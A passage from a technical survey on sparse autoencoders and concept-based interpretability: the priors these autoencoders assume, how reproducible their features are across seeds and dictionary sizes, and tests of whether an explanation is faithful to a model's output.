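(μ/2) Σ wᵢⱼ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches and wᵢⱼ is the weight of a pair. Take a row of four patches and weights of 1. The strengths 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0 have the same sparsity penalty, but the first pattern changes once along the row and the second three times, so the new term is μ/2 for the first and 3μ/2 for the second. A similar term with the opposite sign encourages the local parts of neighbours to differ, and a penalty on their size keeps them from growing without limit. The encoder estimates a patch's smooth part from its neighbours alone, then explains what remains from the patch itself.

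The paper first tested this on synthetic data with known concepts, some spread over regions and some confined to small spots. Concept recovery improved in 288 of 300 settings across four SAE types. Spatial-SAE had the higher mean correlation coefficient in every comparison for Top-K and BatchTopK (which applies the limit to a whole batch), in 98.7% for JumpReLU (which zeroes strengths below a learned threshold) and in 85.7% for ReLU. For every type except JumpReLU, the ordinary SAE always reconstructed the data better.

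These win rates don't show how large the improvements were. A second comparison does, and it isolates the prior's effect by using the same two-part model with μ = 0 as the baseline. The spatial terms raised the F1 score for finding the active concepts by up to 6.9 percentage points. The data did not come from the method's own prior, but they consisted of a smooth part and a local part, which suits the method.

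On DINOv2's activations for ordinary photographs, the paper took the best single feature for each labelled class and divided its F1 score by that of a linear probe. For Top-K SAEs, this ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. Region coherence, which compares the similarity of codes within and across labelled segments at equal distances, rose from 15.5 to 25.9. The increase in the F1 ratio is stronger evidence of better concepts, because the training directly encourages neighbouring codes to agree and so could raise coherence without improving the concepts.

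This SAE captures fine detail less well than the ordinary one. The share of variance it explained was lower by 0.11 for slow variation across the image and by 0.37 for the fastest. The paper argues that this is acceptable because concepts mostly occupy whole regions. That is reasonable for a concept like "grass" but less so for a small shortcut like the date stamp in the earlier experiment on blond hair.

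### Concepts that occur together

The penalty is also a sum over features, so by the same argument the prior treats the concepts at a *single* position as independent. Real concepts are often correlated, and Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied how this affects a network's choice of directions. They trained small autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. If word i has direction wᵢ and fᵢ is 1 when the word is present, its reconstruction is

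ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

The sum is the interference from other words. It can help reconstruct correlated words, although the standard account of superposition treats it as noise. Suppose "Beatles" has ‖w‖² = 0.3 and b = −0.3, and its dot product with each of four related words is 0.25. When "Beatles" appears alone, its reconstructed value is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. When all four related words are also present, the value is 0.3 + 4 × 0.25 − 0.3 = 1. If only one related word is present and "Beatles" is absent, the ReLU turns 0.25 − 0.3 into 0, which is the correct value for "Beatles".

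The trained autoencoder reconstructed the word "Beatles" better with the rest of the passage than without it in 81% of the test passages that contained the word. The months formed a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months appear together more often than distant ones, and a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98. In one model, with an R² of 0.5 as the threshold, a linear decoder could recover 522 of the most frequent words, and another 4,073 required a nonlinear decoder.

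Correlated words had similar directions mainly when the autoencoder had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. With more dimensions, the directions of the months became nearly orthogonal. This complicates the earlier argument from *Toy Models of Superposition* that overlap between co-occurring concepts comes mostly from how the analyst fits the vectors. The overlap may exist in the network itself if the network is under enough pressure to compress.

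Prieto and colleagues did not train SAEs on these representations, but the SAE loss suggests a possible problem. As in the earlier example with the activation (3, 4), one feature pointing between two directions incurs a smaller penalty than two separate features. The penalty therefore favours merging "striped" and "hooves" if they occur together often enough, even when the network represents them separately.

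However, a regular shape can also arise without correlations, because the network computes with it. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict the direction from one US city to another, on data with no correlations between the cities. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy was 97.9% normally, 93.2% when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions, and 22.4% when they removed those directions.

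### Concepts that need several dimensions

A single direction may be the wrong unit for a concept like the day of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multidimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift of the axes separates it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would form a reducible feature if they varied independently. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position limits its possible vertical positions.

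To find such features, they grouped the features of GPT-2's SAEs by the cosine similarity of their directions. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and scored the resulting shapes for irreducibility. Among 1,000 groups, those for days of the week, months of the year and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and all three formed circles.

An ordinary SAE covers a circle with many features because a single feature pointing at Tuesday incurs a smaller penalty than a combination of two features along the axes. The result is seven features for the seven days, without their order.

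The order of the days affects the network's answers. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral got 31 of 49 right and Llama got 29. When the researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set all other directions to their average, the answer changed almost as much as when they replaced the whole activation, at least in early layers. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of 49 questions correctly, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

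Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extended the question to other curved shapes, or manifolds, including those for colours, temperatures and years. They distinguish three outcomes:

- **Capture:** a small fixed group of features, no larger than the number of dimensions the shape needs, rebuilds all of it.
- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own stretch of the shape, and the features rarely fire together.
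- **Dilution:** many overlapping features cover the shape redundantly.

They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept only those that explained over 85% of the variance. They classified the result as dilution because reconstructing a shape as well as the full SAE did took far more features than the shape has dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade. Someone who inspected only one of these features would be unlikely to conclude that the model represents years along a curve.

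#### Is the weekday circle continuous?

A model's activations for the seven days of the week can lie on a circle even if the points between them don't represent times in between. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while steps of the same size off the circle, along the difference between "early" and "late", changed it by one to two hours.

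Activations from ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps between the days either. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift that each context applies to all seven days, the activations formed seven separate clusters. When they moved activations around the circle at layer 2, the model's behaviour changed in steps. It changed smoothly only when they intervened near the output, at layer 28. Bhalla and colleagues also saw smooth changes when they moved activations between days, so the choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement.

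On this evidence, an SAE with one feature per day describes weekdays better than the circle would lead us to expect, although it still omits the calendar order. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are discrete, so their result may not apply to colours or temperatures.

### Concepts that combine

An SAE also assumes that features add up: a feature contributes the same direction whichever others are active. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, object that "star" plus "coffee" doesn't give "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE needs a separate feature for the company, or else it can't distinguish the company from a text that merely mentions stars and coffee. PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder but adds products of strengths to the reconstruction:

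x ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢ aᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ bᵢⱼ + (a similar term for triples)

The direction bᵢⱼ contributes only if features i and j are both active. PolySAE builds all these directions from a small shared set to avoid learning a separate one for every pair. This adds about 3% to the parameter count on GPT-2.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with three types of SAE on four language models. When they used the single best feature to classify texts, PolySAE's mean F1 score was about 8 points higher, at similar reconstruction error. The gain was 11 to 12 points on GPT-2 but only 1 to 5 on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model, where scores on some tasks fell. For example, the score for recognising sentiment in Amazon reviews was 71.8 with the Top-K SAE and 64.5 with PolySAE.

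The evidence that the products represent composition is less clear. Their strength hardly correlated with how often two features occur together (r = 0.06), whereas the covariance of an ordinary SAE's features correlated strongly with it (r = 0.82). This contrast is unsurprising, because covariance largely measures co-occurrence. A language model rated 8,550 of 70,000 pairs (12%) as highly interpretable combinations. Steering also improved. For 21 of 27 concepts, adding the directions of two features moved the target word, such as "Keystone" for "Canada" and "oil", closer to the top of GPT-2's predictions than an ordinary SAE did. However, this test added the two features' ordinary directions aᵢ and aⱼ, not the interaction direction bᵢⱼ. It therefore shows that training with products improves the ordinary features, but provides little evidence about the products themselves.

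### When a false assumption is good enough

A false prior can still lead to useful codes, because the reconstruction error outweighs the prior when the activations contain enough information. On web text, Temporal Feature Analysis and an ordinary BatchTopK SAE had the same normalised error, 0.139. When Koromilas and colleagues replaced a model's activations with reconstructions, ordinary SAEs preserved its predictions as well as PolySAE did, to within 0.003 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Bhalla and colleagues say that a geometric mismatch is not enough to reject SAEs, since a good reconstruction must preserve the geometry somewhere in the code. For example, Engels and colleagues found the circle for weekdays with ordinary SAEs.

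The independence assumption may also suit some layers better than others. When Temporal Feature Analysis was trained on a late layer of Llama, the new part came to dominate, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may have the right prior for that layer.

The harm from the prior depends on what the user concludes. The prior gives little reason to doubt that the network represents a patch as striped when a "striped" feature is active on it. But if the feature is inactive on half of a zebra, the user can't conclude that the network represents no stripes there, because a near-copy of the feature may be active instead. Near-copies can also mislead users who count features, rank them by importance or steer one of them.

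### How to detect a mismatch

The SAE's loss can't reveal that it ignores the layout, because it is the same for shuffled activations. The user has to test the activations directly:

1. Predict each patch's activation from its neighbours with a linear regression, and measure the variance explained on held-out images.
2. Repeat this with equally many random patches from the same image.
3. Repeat both steps with the SAE's codes in place of the activations.

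Suppose true neighbours explain 60% of the variance in the activations and random patches from the same image explain 45%. The shared subject then accounts for the 45%, and the layout for another 15 points. If the same difference is only 3 points for the codes, the SAE has probably split concepts that extend over several patches. For text, the neighbours can be the preceding words, and the control can be random earlier words from the same document.

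The other assumptions need different tests:

| Assumption | Sign of a mismatch | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Every position needs about equally many concepts | Reconstruction error rises along a text | The same words near the start of a text |
| Each concept has one direction | A group of features fires together, or its members exclude each other, and their joint reconstruction forms a curve | Random groups of features that are active equally often |
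| Places between known values have a meaning | Natural inputs lie there, and moving an activation there has an intermediate effect | Steps of the same length in random directions |
| Features add up | The reconstruction error has a consistent direction when two features are both active | The error when only one of them is active |

To find the groups in the second row, checking which features are active together is safer than comparing the angles between them. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on features for colours, days and temperature. The cosine between directions failed to recover the groups, while two measures of joint activity separated them clearly. One was the probability that a feature is active given that another is. The other was an Ising model, which estimates how strongly two features promote or inhibit each other after accounting for the other features. They tested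 only three features per concept, and they warn that grouping features afterwards remains unreliable when some features respond to several concepts.

If a test finds a mismatch, the user can train an SAE with the missing structure and check whether the explanation changes. A more flexible model may find different features for reasons unrelated to that structure, so the comparison should include the same architecture with the new term switched off, as in the test of Spatial-SAE with μ = 0.

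## Checking whether discovered concepts are distinct and reproducible

An explanation built from a list of discovered concepts is easier to trust if each entry stands for a different concept and if repeating the discovery produces the same entries. Most of the evidence on this comes from SAEs, whose dictionaries are so large that several kinds of error can go unnoticed.

### How a list of concepts fails

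Two features are duplicates if they stand for the same concept. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) measures duplication on artificial activations, whose true concepts are known. It matches each feature to the true concept closest to it in direction. The uniqueness score is the number of different concepts matched, divided by the number of features. If five features match "striped", "striped", "striped", "hooves" and "grass", the score is 3/5 = 0.6.

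Splitting spreads one concept over several features that each cover part of it. "Striped" may become "striped belly" and "striped wing", with no feature for stripes in general. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give a different example, in which "striped belly" becomes one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Mueller and colleagues found about ten features per concept, which may also reflect splitting.

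In absorption, a general feature exists but stays silent on inputs where a more specific feature fires. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found a clear case in SAEs trained on gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns a whole text into one vector. The table shows how often each feature fired on words with a given beginning:

| SAE size | Feature | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
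|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | starts with "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | starts with "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | starts with "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | starts with "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE of size 2,048, the direction of the "ab" feature contains some of the direction for "a", so the SAE can represent "abandon" with one active feature instead of two. Someone who inspected this SAE might wrongly conclude that the model usually ignores the "a" in "abandon".

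A list of discovered concepts can also miss rare ones. A feature for a watermark that appears in one photograph in 100,000 hardly reduces the average reconstruction error, so training tends to use the feature for something more common. People looking for unusual shortcuts may therefore not find them in the list.

### The procedure

1. Match the features to labelled concepts, allowing several features per concept, and check that they respond when only that concept changes.
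2. Retrain with another random seed, another dictionary size and other data, and count how many features have a counterpart each time.
3. Train the same type of SAE on artificial activations with known concepts, and count how many it recovers.
4. Repeat the measurements on SAEs with random parts.

### Matching features to labelled concepts

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. They matched the features to annotated attributes in the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, and to object labels in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Their method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, treats each feature as either on or off:

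1. Choose the feature that agrees best with the concept's labels.
2. Set aside the labelled pictures that it covers, and choose the feature that agrees best with the rest.
3. Stop when another feature no longer improves the F1 score of the whole group, or after three features.

The F1 score is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. Suppose that pictures 1 to 6 show stripes, and that feature A fires on pictures 1 to 4, B on 1 to 3 and C on 5 to 7. Alone, they score 0.80, 0.67 and 0.44. A and B score highest, but B adds nothing to A because A already fires on pictures 1 to 3. Matching pursuit chooses A and then C, which together score 12/13 ≈ 0.92.

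Allowing several features improved the match for all four SAE types on both collections. Large dictionaries also produce more matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE. The best SAEs still scored well below linear probes on the same activations, so the activations contained some information about the attributes that was not available in individual features.

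The method counts a concept as present if *any* feature in the group fires. This works when "striped" has split into "striped belly" and "striped wing", but not for the paper's own example of "striped belly", which requires both a feature for stripes and one for bellies. If 40 birds have stripes somewhere, 50 have a visible belly, and the 20 in both groups are the ones with striped bellies, the stripe feature alone scores 0.67. Combining the two features with "or" lowers the score to 0.44, while "and" raises it to 1.

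Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, study features combined with "and". They prove that a group of ReLU features can pick out a concept exactly only if no other inputs lie in the region that the concept's activations enclose (or arbitrarily close to it). More splitting can't help if, for example, horses lie between different kinds of zebra. They also point out that matching concepts to features can give different answers from matching features to concepts. A feature may fire on every tiger, and so appear in the list for "tiger", but also fire on every car. An analyst should therefore also check everything that activates each matched feature.

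#### Changing one attribute in a picture

A feature can match a concept just because the two occur together in the photographs. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. For example, they changed a bird's solid breast to a spotted one, or removed an umbrella from an everyday scene. They checked the results with a classifier and by hand.

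Their score, TAPAScore, is the average change in the features matched to the added attribute minus the average change in those matched to the removed one. Each group of features counts as 1 if any of them fires and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose "spotted" replaces "solid". If the "spotted" group switches on in 60% of pairs and off in 5%, its average change is 0.55. If the "solid" group switches off in 40% and never switches on, its average change is −0.40, and the score is 0.95. The maximum is 2 for the birds but 1 for the scenes, where nothing is added, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

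Both the matching score and TAPAScore fell sharply when the researchers replaced the trained SAE with an untrained one. Among other common measures, a score for whether a feature responds to a single concept hardly changed, and a measure of how well the SAE preserves similarities between inputs was higher for the untrained SAE.

Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. For Top-K SAEs on the bird pictures, matching improved up to a size of 2,048, while TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. On the scenes, a higher matching score did not predict a higher TAPAScore across SAEs. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderate sizes, although they tested only sizes from 128 to 4,096. The edits show only whether a feature responds to a concept, not whether the vision model uses that concept.

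### Retraining with another seed, size or dataset

To compare two SAEs, Peng and colleagues pair the SAEs' features one to one and require the directions in each pair to have a cosine of at least 0.7. Random directions in these spaces almost never come that close. But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of 46 degrees, and matched features may behave differently. The "a" feature in the SAE of size 2,048 has a cosine of roughly 0.9 with the one in the largest SAE, but the first fires on 24% of "ab" words and the second on 95%. Comparing when the features fire is therefore also worthwhile.

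In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their initial weights. For an SAE with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models and several SAE types, though ReLU SAEs were more stable than Top-K SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Their research group, EleutherAI, reported an overlap of about 53% in another comparison and found that smaller SAEs overlap more. Many of the unshared features were interpretable, so an interpretable feature may not reappear when the SAE is retrained with a different seed.

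Peng and colleagues found the same decline with size on gemini-embedding-2. The last column shows how many features had a counterpart in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072:

| SAE size | Shared with another seed | Present in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

Low overlap between seeds could mean either that the features are arbitrary or that each SAE recovered a different subset of a larger set of real concepts. If a network had 400,000 equally common concepts and each SAE recovered 131,000 of them at random, two SAEs would share only about a third of their features, even though every feature was real.

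Comparing SAEs of different sizes helps distinguish these explanations, because a larger SAE should contain more of the real concepts. On a second embedding model, llama-embed-nemotron-8b, 69.4% of the features at size 4,096 appeared in every larger SAE, close to the 72.6% for Gemini. Peng and colleagues also compared when the features fire, which gave 66.4% and 59.7%. Features that fire often were more likely to persist. The forum post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports that larger SAEs also learn new features.

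They then trained SAEs of size 16,384 on different collections of text, including one with and one without data from Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of the features had a counterpart in an SAE trained on another collection. For principal components the overlap was at most 15%, with a median of 1%, so similarity between the collections doesn't fully explain the result.

Such comparisons need different initial weights as well as different data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that after 10% of training, most directions in one SAE still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their random starting points. Two SAEs could therefore match partly because they started from the same weights. A shared starting point doesn't explain the persistence across sizes, since Peng and colleagues got almost the same figures when they retrained the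 smaller SAEs with other seeds.

### Artificial data with known concepts

No one has a complete list of a real network's concepts, so Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from a known list. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and average number of active features, which nobody knows for a real network.

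In the first version, all concepts were equally common. Three types of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any feature. The Top-K SAE recovered 99.9% of the concepts.

In the second version, the most common concepts appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Top-K recovered 43% of the concepts and the other types 7–9%, nearly all of them common. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of concepts account for about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most concepts and still describe much of a typical activation.

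An SAE can also reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, it can combine 20 that happen to add up to something close to the activation. This is clear in the first version, because common concepts can't explain the result there.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. Some concepts are correlated, and most belong to a hierarchy in which a specific concept can appear only with its parent. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features and measured how well each feature detects its closest concept. The best type, Matryoshka, reached a mean F1 of about 0.88, while probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common concepts reached 0.974. The SAEs that reconstructed their inputs best, which choose their active features one after another, were poor at both detecting concepts and recovering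 their directions. SAEs allowed more active features missed fewer appearances of a concept but gave more false alarms.

The ranking of SAE types is less certain. When Korznikov and colleagues ran *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs came last of four types. The mean cosine similarity between each true concept and its closest feature was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for Top-K. Their training settings and recovery measure differed from those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test ordinary Top-K SAEs. Neither ranking alone is therefore enough to choose an SAE type.

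### Features that match but never fire

The feature whose direction is closest to a concept's may not respond to that concept at all. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 concepts into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of them, and for each of these, a Top-K SAE had a feature whose direction matched the concept's with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. Two of these 22 features had cosines above 0.999 but never fired in 500 tests with their concept present, and removing them had no effect on the output.

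This happened because the network had given opposite directions to the two concepts in each of two pairs. Suppose "striped" has the direction (1, 0) and "hooves" has (−1, 0). An SAE may learn a single feature with the direction (1, 0). Its absolute cosine similarity with both concepts is 1, but because of the ReLU in the encoder, the feature activates only for stripes. Monitoring this feature would therefore never detect hooves, although setting it to a negative value would still produce the hooves direction.

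In a deliberately worse SAE, 17 of the 22 features never fired, which is where the paper's 77% figure comes from. Most of the 17 were below the 0.90 threshold, so few people would have called them recovered. In a repeat experiment, 3 of the 18 features above the threshold never fired. On a public SAE for GPT-2, only 7 of 83 concepts had a close enough match, and one of the seven matched features never fired. These samples are too small to estimate how common the problem is in real networks, but researchers can test for it with little effort by keeping the sign of the cosine and checking that the feature fires when the concept is present.

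### Comparing with random baselines

Interpretable features and successful edits seem to show that an SAE has found real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs in which some parts stayed random:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** each feature responds to a random direction, and training sets only its threshold and what it adds to the reconstruction.
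- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They compared these baselines with ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For interpretability, one language model described each feature from the texts that activate it most, and another used the description to predict which texts activate it. The best baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. The other results, for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features, were:

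| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The paper's main comparisons, 0.69 with 0.72 for probing and 0.73 with 0.72 for editing, use the best baseline for each task. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across three model layers and two SAE types, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. But the differences in probing and editing were often small, so a good score on these tests isn't enough to show that the SAE found the network's concepts.

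The dictionary holds 73,728 random features, so some match a concept by chance, which helps them at probing. On RAVEL, the editing test, a method that changes nothing scores about 0.5. On the other two layers, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so we can conclude little from their similarity to the baselines there.

The soft-frozen decoder is also not entirely random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such an SAE has practically no chance of reaching a given concept's direction, but it can move part of the way there. If r is a random starting direction and f is a concept's direction at right angles to it, then 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. The baseline that matched the trained SAE at editing could therefore have learned a good deal about the network's concepts. When the researchers tightened the constraint to 0.95,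 which allows a cosine of at most about 0.31 with such a concept, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

Klotz and colleagues' measures distinguished trained SAEs from random ones, but this is easier than distinguishing them from partly frozen SAEs, because no part of the random SAEs had been trained. Testing partly frozen SAEs on the same edited images would show whether TAPAScore can also distinguish those from fully trained ones.

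### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues think that networks have one true list of concepts, which they call atomic features. They assume a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a weighted sum of directions from a list of M concepts. At most K concepts are active for any input, and the weights, or concept strengths, are never negative. The directions must be different enough that no combination of up to 2K of them nearly cancels out. Every set of K concepts must also occur together in the inputs, with enough different strengths.

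Under these conditions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe all activations exactly with fewer than K active features per input. A dictionary of the same size and sparsity must be the true one, apart from the order of its entries. A smaller dictionary needs at least 2K active features for some inputs. The theorem does not cover larger dictionaries that use K or more active features per input.

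Sparsity makes this possible by removing the ambiguity in the earlier bell-curve example. If many photographs show only stripes, the pair "striped" and "hooves" describes each of them with one active concept, while the pair "striped plus hooves" and "striped minus hooves" needs two.

The theorem alone can't be tested on a real SAE, which reconstructs activations only approximately and is probably too small. Their second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. It says that a dictionary of size m recovers concept i if

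pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain concept i, T(m) is the sum of pᵢ over all concepts except the m most common, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, and the dictionary recovers more of the common concepts. The theorem assumes that every input contains exactly K concepts, that the SAE uses the same K, that no concept always appears with another, and that the SAE's error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size.

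The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to 1/i², the number of concepts the theorem covers grows like an unknown constant times √m, and √m is only 64 when m = 4,096. Peng and colleagues found nearly 3,000 persistent features at that size, and their simulations also recovered far more concepts than the theorem guarantees. The measured persistence agrees with the theory's prediction, but the theorem doesn't explain why it is so high.

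#### Why a lost feature can return

Peng and colleagues use the theory to explain why the "a" feature disappears and returns. Suppose a network has concepts for "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with only one feature available for them learns a general "pet" feature. With two, it loses the general feature and learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat" instead. With three, it can learn all three concepts. A version of the recovery principle for such hierarchies predicts that large enough SAEs recover both general and specific concepts.

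They tested this on word beginnings, cities with their countries and continents, and the classification of species. At every level of all three hierarchies, average detection was best at a dictionary size of 65,536 or 131,072. The "a" feature was no longer temporarily lost when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest one. Splitting may therefore come mainly from too tight a limit on active features, which an analyst can loosen without training a larger dictionary.

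This seems to conflict with Klotz and colleagues' advice to use moderate dictionary sizes, but the two studies used different methods. Klotz and colleagues usually limited active features to 32 at every dictionary size, whereas Peng and colleagues raised the limit from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. Klotz and colleagues also trained on far fewer inputs and measured responses to edited pictures as well as agreement with labels.

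### Where the two sides conflict

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses. Peng and colleagues conclude that such a list probably exists and that larger SAEs recover more of it. Their measurements agree more than their conclusions, since both found low overlap between seeds in large SAEs. The high persistence at size 4,096 mostly concerns common concepts, so it is weak evidence about the rare ones that fill the rest of a large dictionary.

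The results of Korznikov and colleagues are harder to compare with those of Peng and colleagues, because the experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Korznikov and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Middle and later layers of two language models, one vector per token | Outputs of two embedding models, one vector per text |
| Active features | 80 to 320, or 20 on artificial data | 32 to 128 |
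| Matching | Closest feature to each true concept, on artificial data only | One-to-one pairs of features from two SAEs, cosine of at least 0.7 |
| Baseline | SAEs with random parts | Principal components |

The results on artificial data don't refute the recovery principle, because the theorem requires SAEs to approach the best possible error and these were far from it. They left about 30% of the variance unexplained, even though their dictionary was as large as the true list of concepts and so allowed almost perfect reconstruction. The disagreement is about whether ordinary training gets close enough to the best possible error on real networks. The artificial data were also unusually crowded, with one active concept for every five dimensions, compared with at most one active feature for every 24 in Peng and colleagues' SAEs for Gemini. But crowding can't be the whole explanation, because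 Top-K recovered nearly all the concepts from data that were just as crowded when all concepts were equally common.

Neither group applied its strongest test to the other's SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues did not check whether features return with another seed, and their baselines would almost certainly fail that test. Two SAEs with different random directions would share almost no features at a cosine of 0.7. Even if two soft-frozen directions moved as far as possible towards the same concept, their cosine would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Persistence across seeds is therefore evidence of learning that these baselines can't produce. But the SAEs may have learned regularities in the texts rather than anything specific to the network. Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found features even in language models with random weights, and Peng and colleagues don't report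 a control using such models.

One experiment would bear on both positions. It would use a layer that Korznikov and colleagues have already studied, such as layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

1. Train SAEs at several sizes and sparsities, with several seeds for each, and add the three frozen baselines.
2. Train the same SAEs on a copy of the network with random weights.
3. Divide the features of the ordinary SAEs into those that persist across seeds and sizes and those that don't, and compare features that fire equally often.
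4. Measure how well each group detects concepts and edits the network's answers.

If the theory of atomic features is right, the persistent features should do clearly better than the other features and the baselines, and far fewer features should persist in the random network. If persistent features do no better, or persist equally often in the random network, their stability is a poor reason to think that the network uses them. A less demanding version of the test could use *SynthSAEBench*, where researchers can check directly whether the features that return with every seed are the true concepts.

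## Checking whether the explanation reproduces the model's output

A list of distinct, reproducible concepts can still leave out most of what determines a prediction. To find out, one can try to recover the network's output from the explanation alone. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, define faithfulness through the gap between the two:

gap = average over inputs x of d(y(x), s(E(x)))

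Here y(x) is the network's output and E(x) is the explanation. The surrogate s turns the explanation into a predicted output, and d measures the difference between this prediction and y(x). A gap of 0 means the explanation is completely faithful, but the gap depends on the choice of s and d.

Many papers delete the concepts that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes, which avoids having to choose a surrogate. These deletion tests are easy to run, but their results are hard to interpret.

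### The procedure

1. Write down the rule by which a reader should get from the concepts to the answer, and use it as the surrogate.
2. Apply it to held-out inputs from every class, and compare the scores of all classes with the network's.
3. Repeat with random importances, then with random concept vectors as well. The gap should grow.
4. Keep only the top k concepts, then remove only those, and compare both results with k random concepts that are active on the same input.
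5. Repeat step 4 with a different replacement value for the deleted concepts.
6. Add concepts that the input lacks, and check whether any of them lower the score.

### Keeping and removing the top concepts

The top concepts are sufficient if they preserve the output on their own, and comprehensive if the output collapses without them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) credits both ideas to DeYoung and colleagues (2020) and measures them by counting changed predictions. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, use the logit, which is the class score before the network converts it to a probability:

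Suff@k = average of (ℓ − ℓ_keep) / |ℓ|

Comp@k = average of (ℓ − ℓ_remove) / |ℓ|

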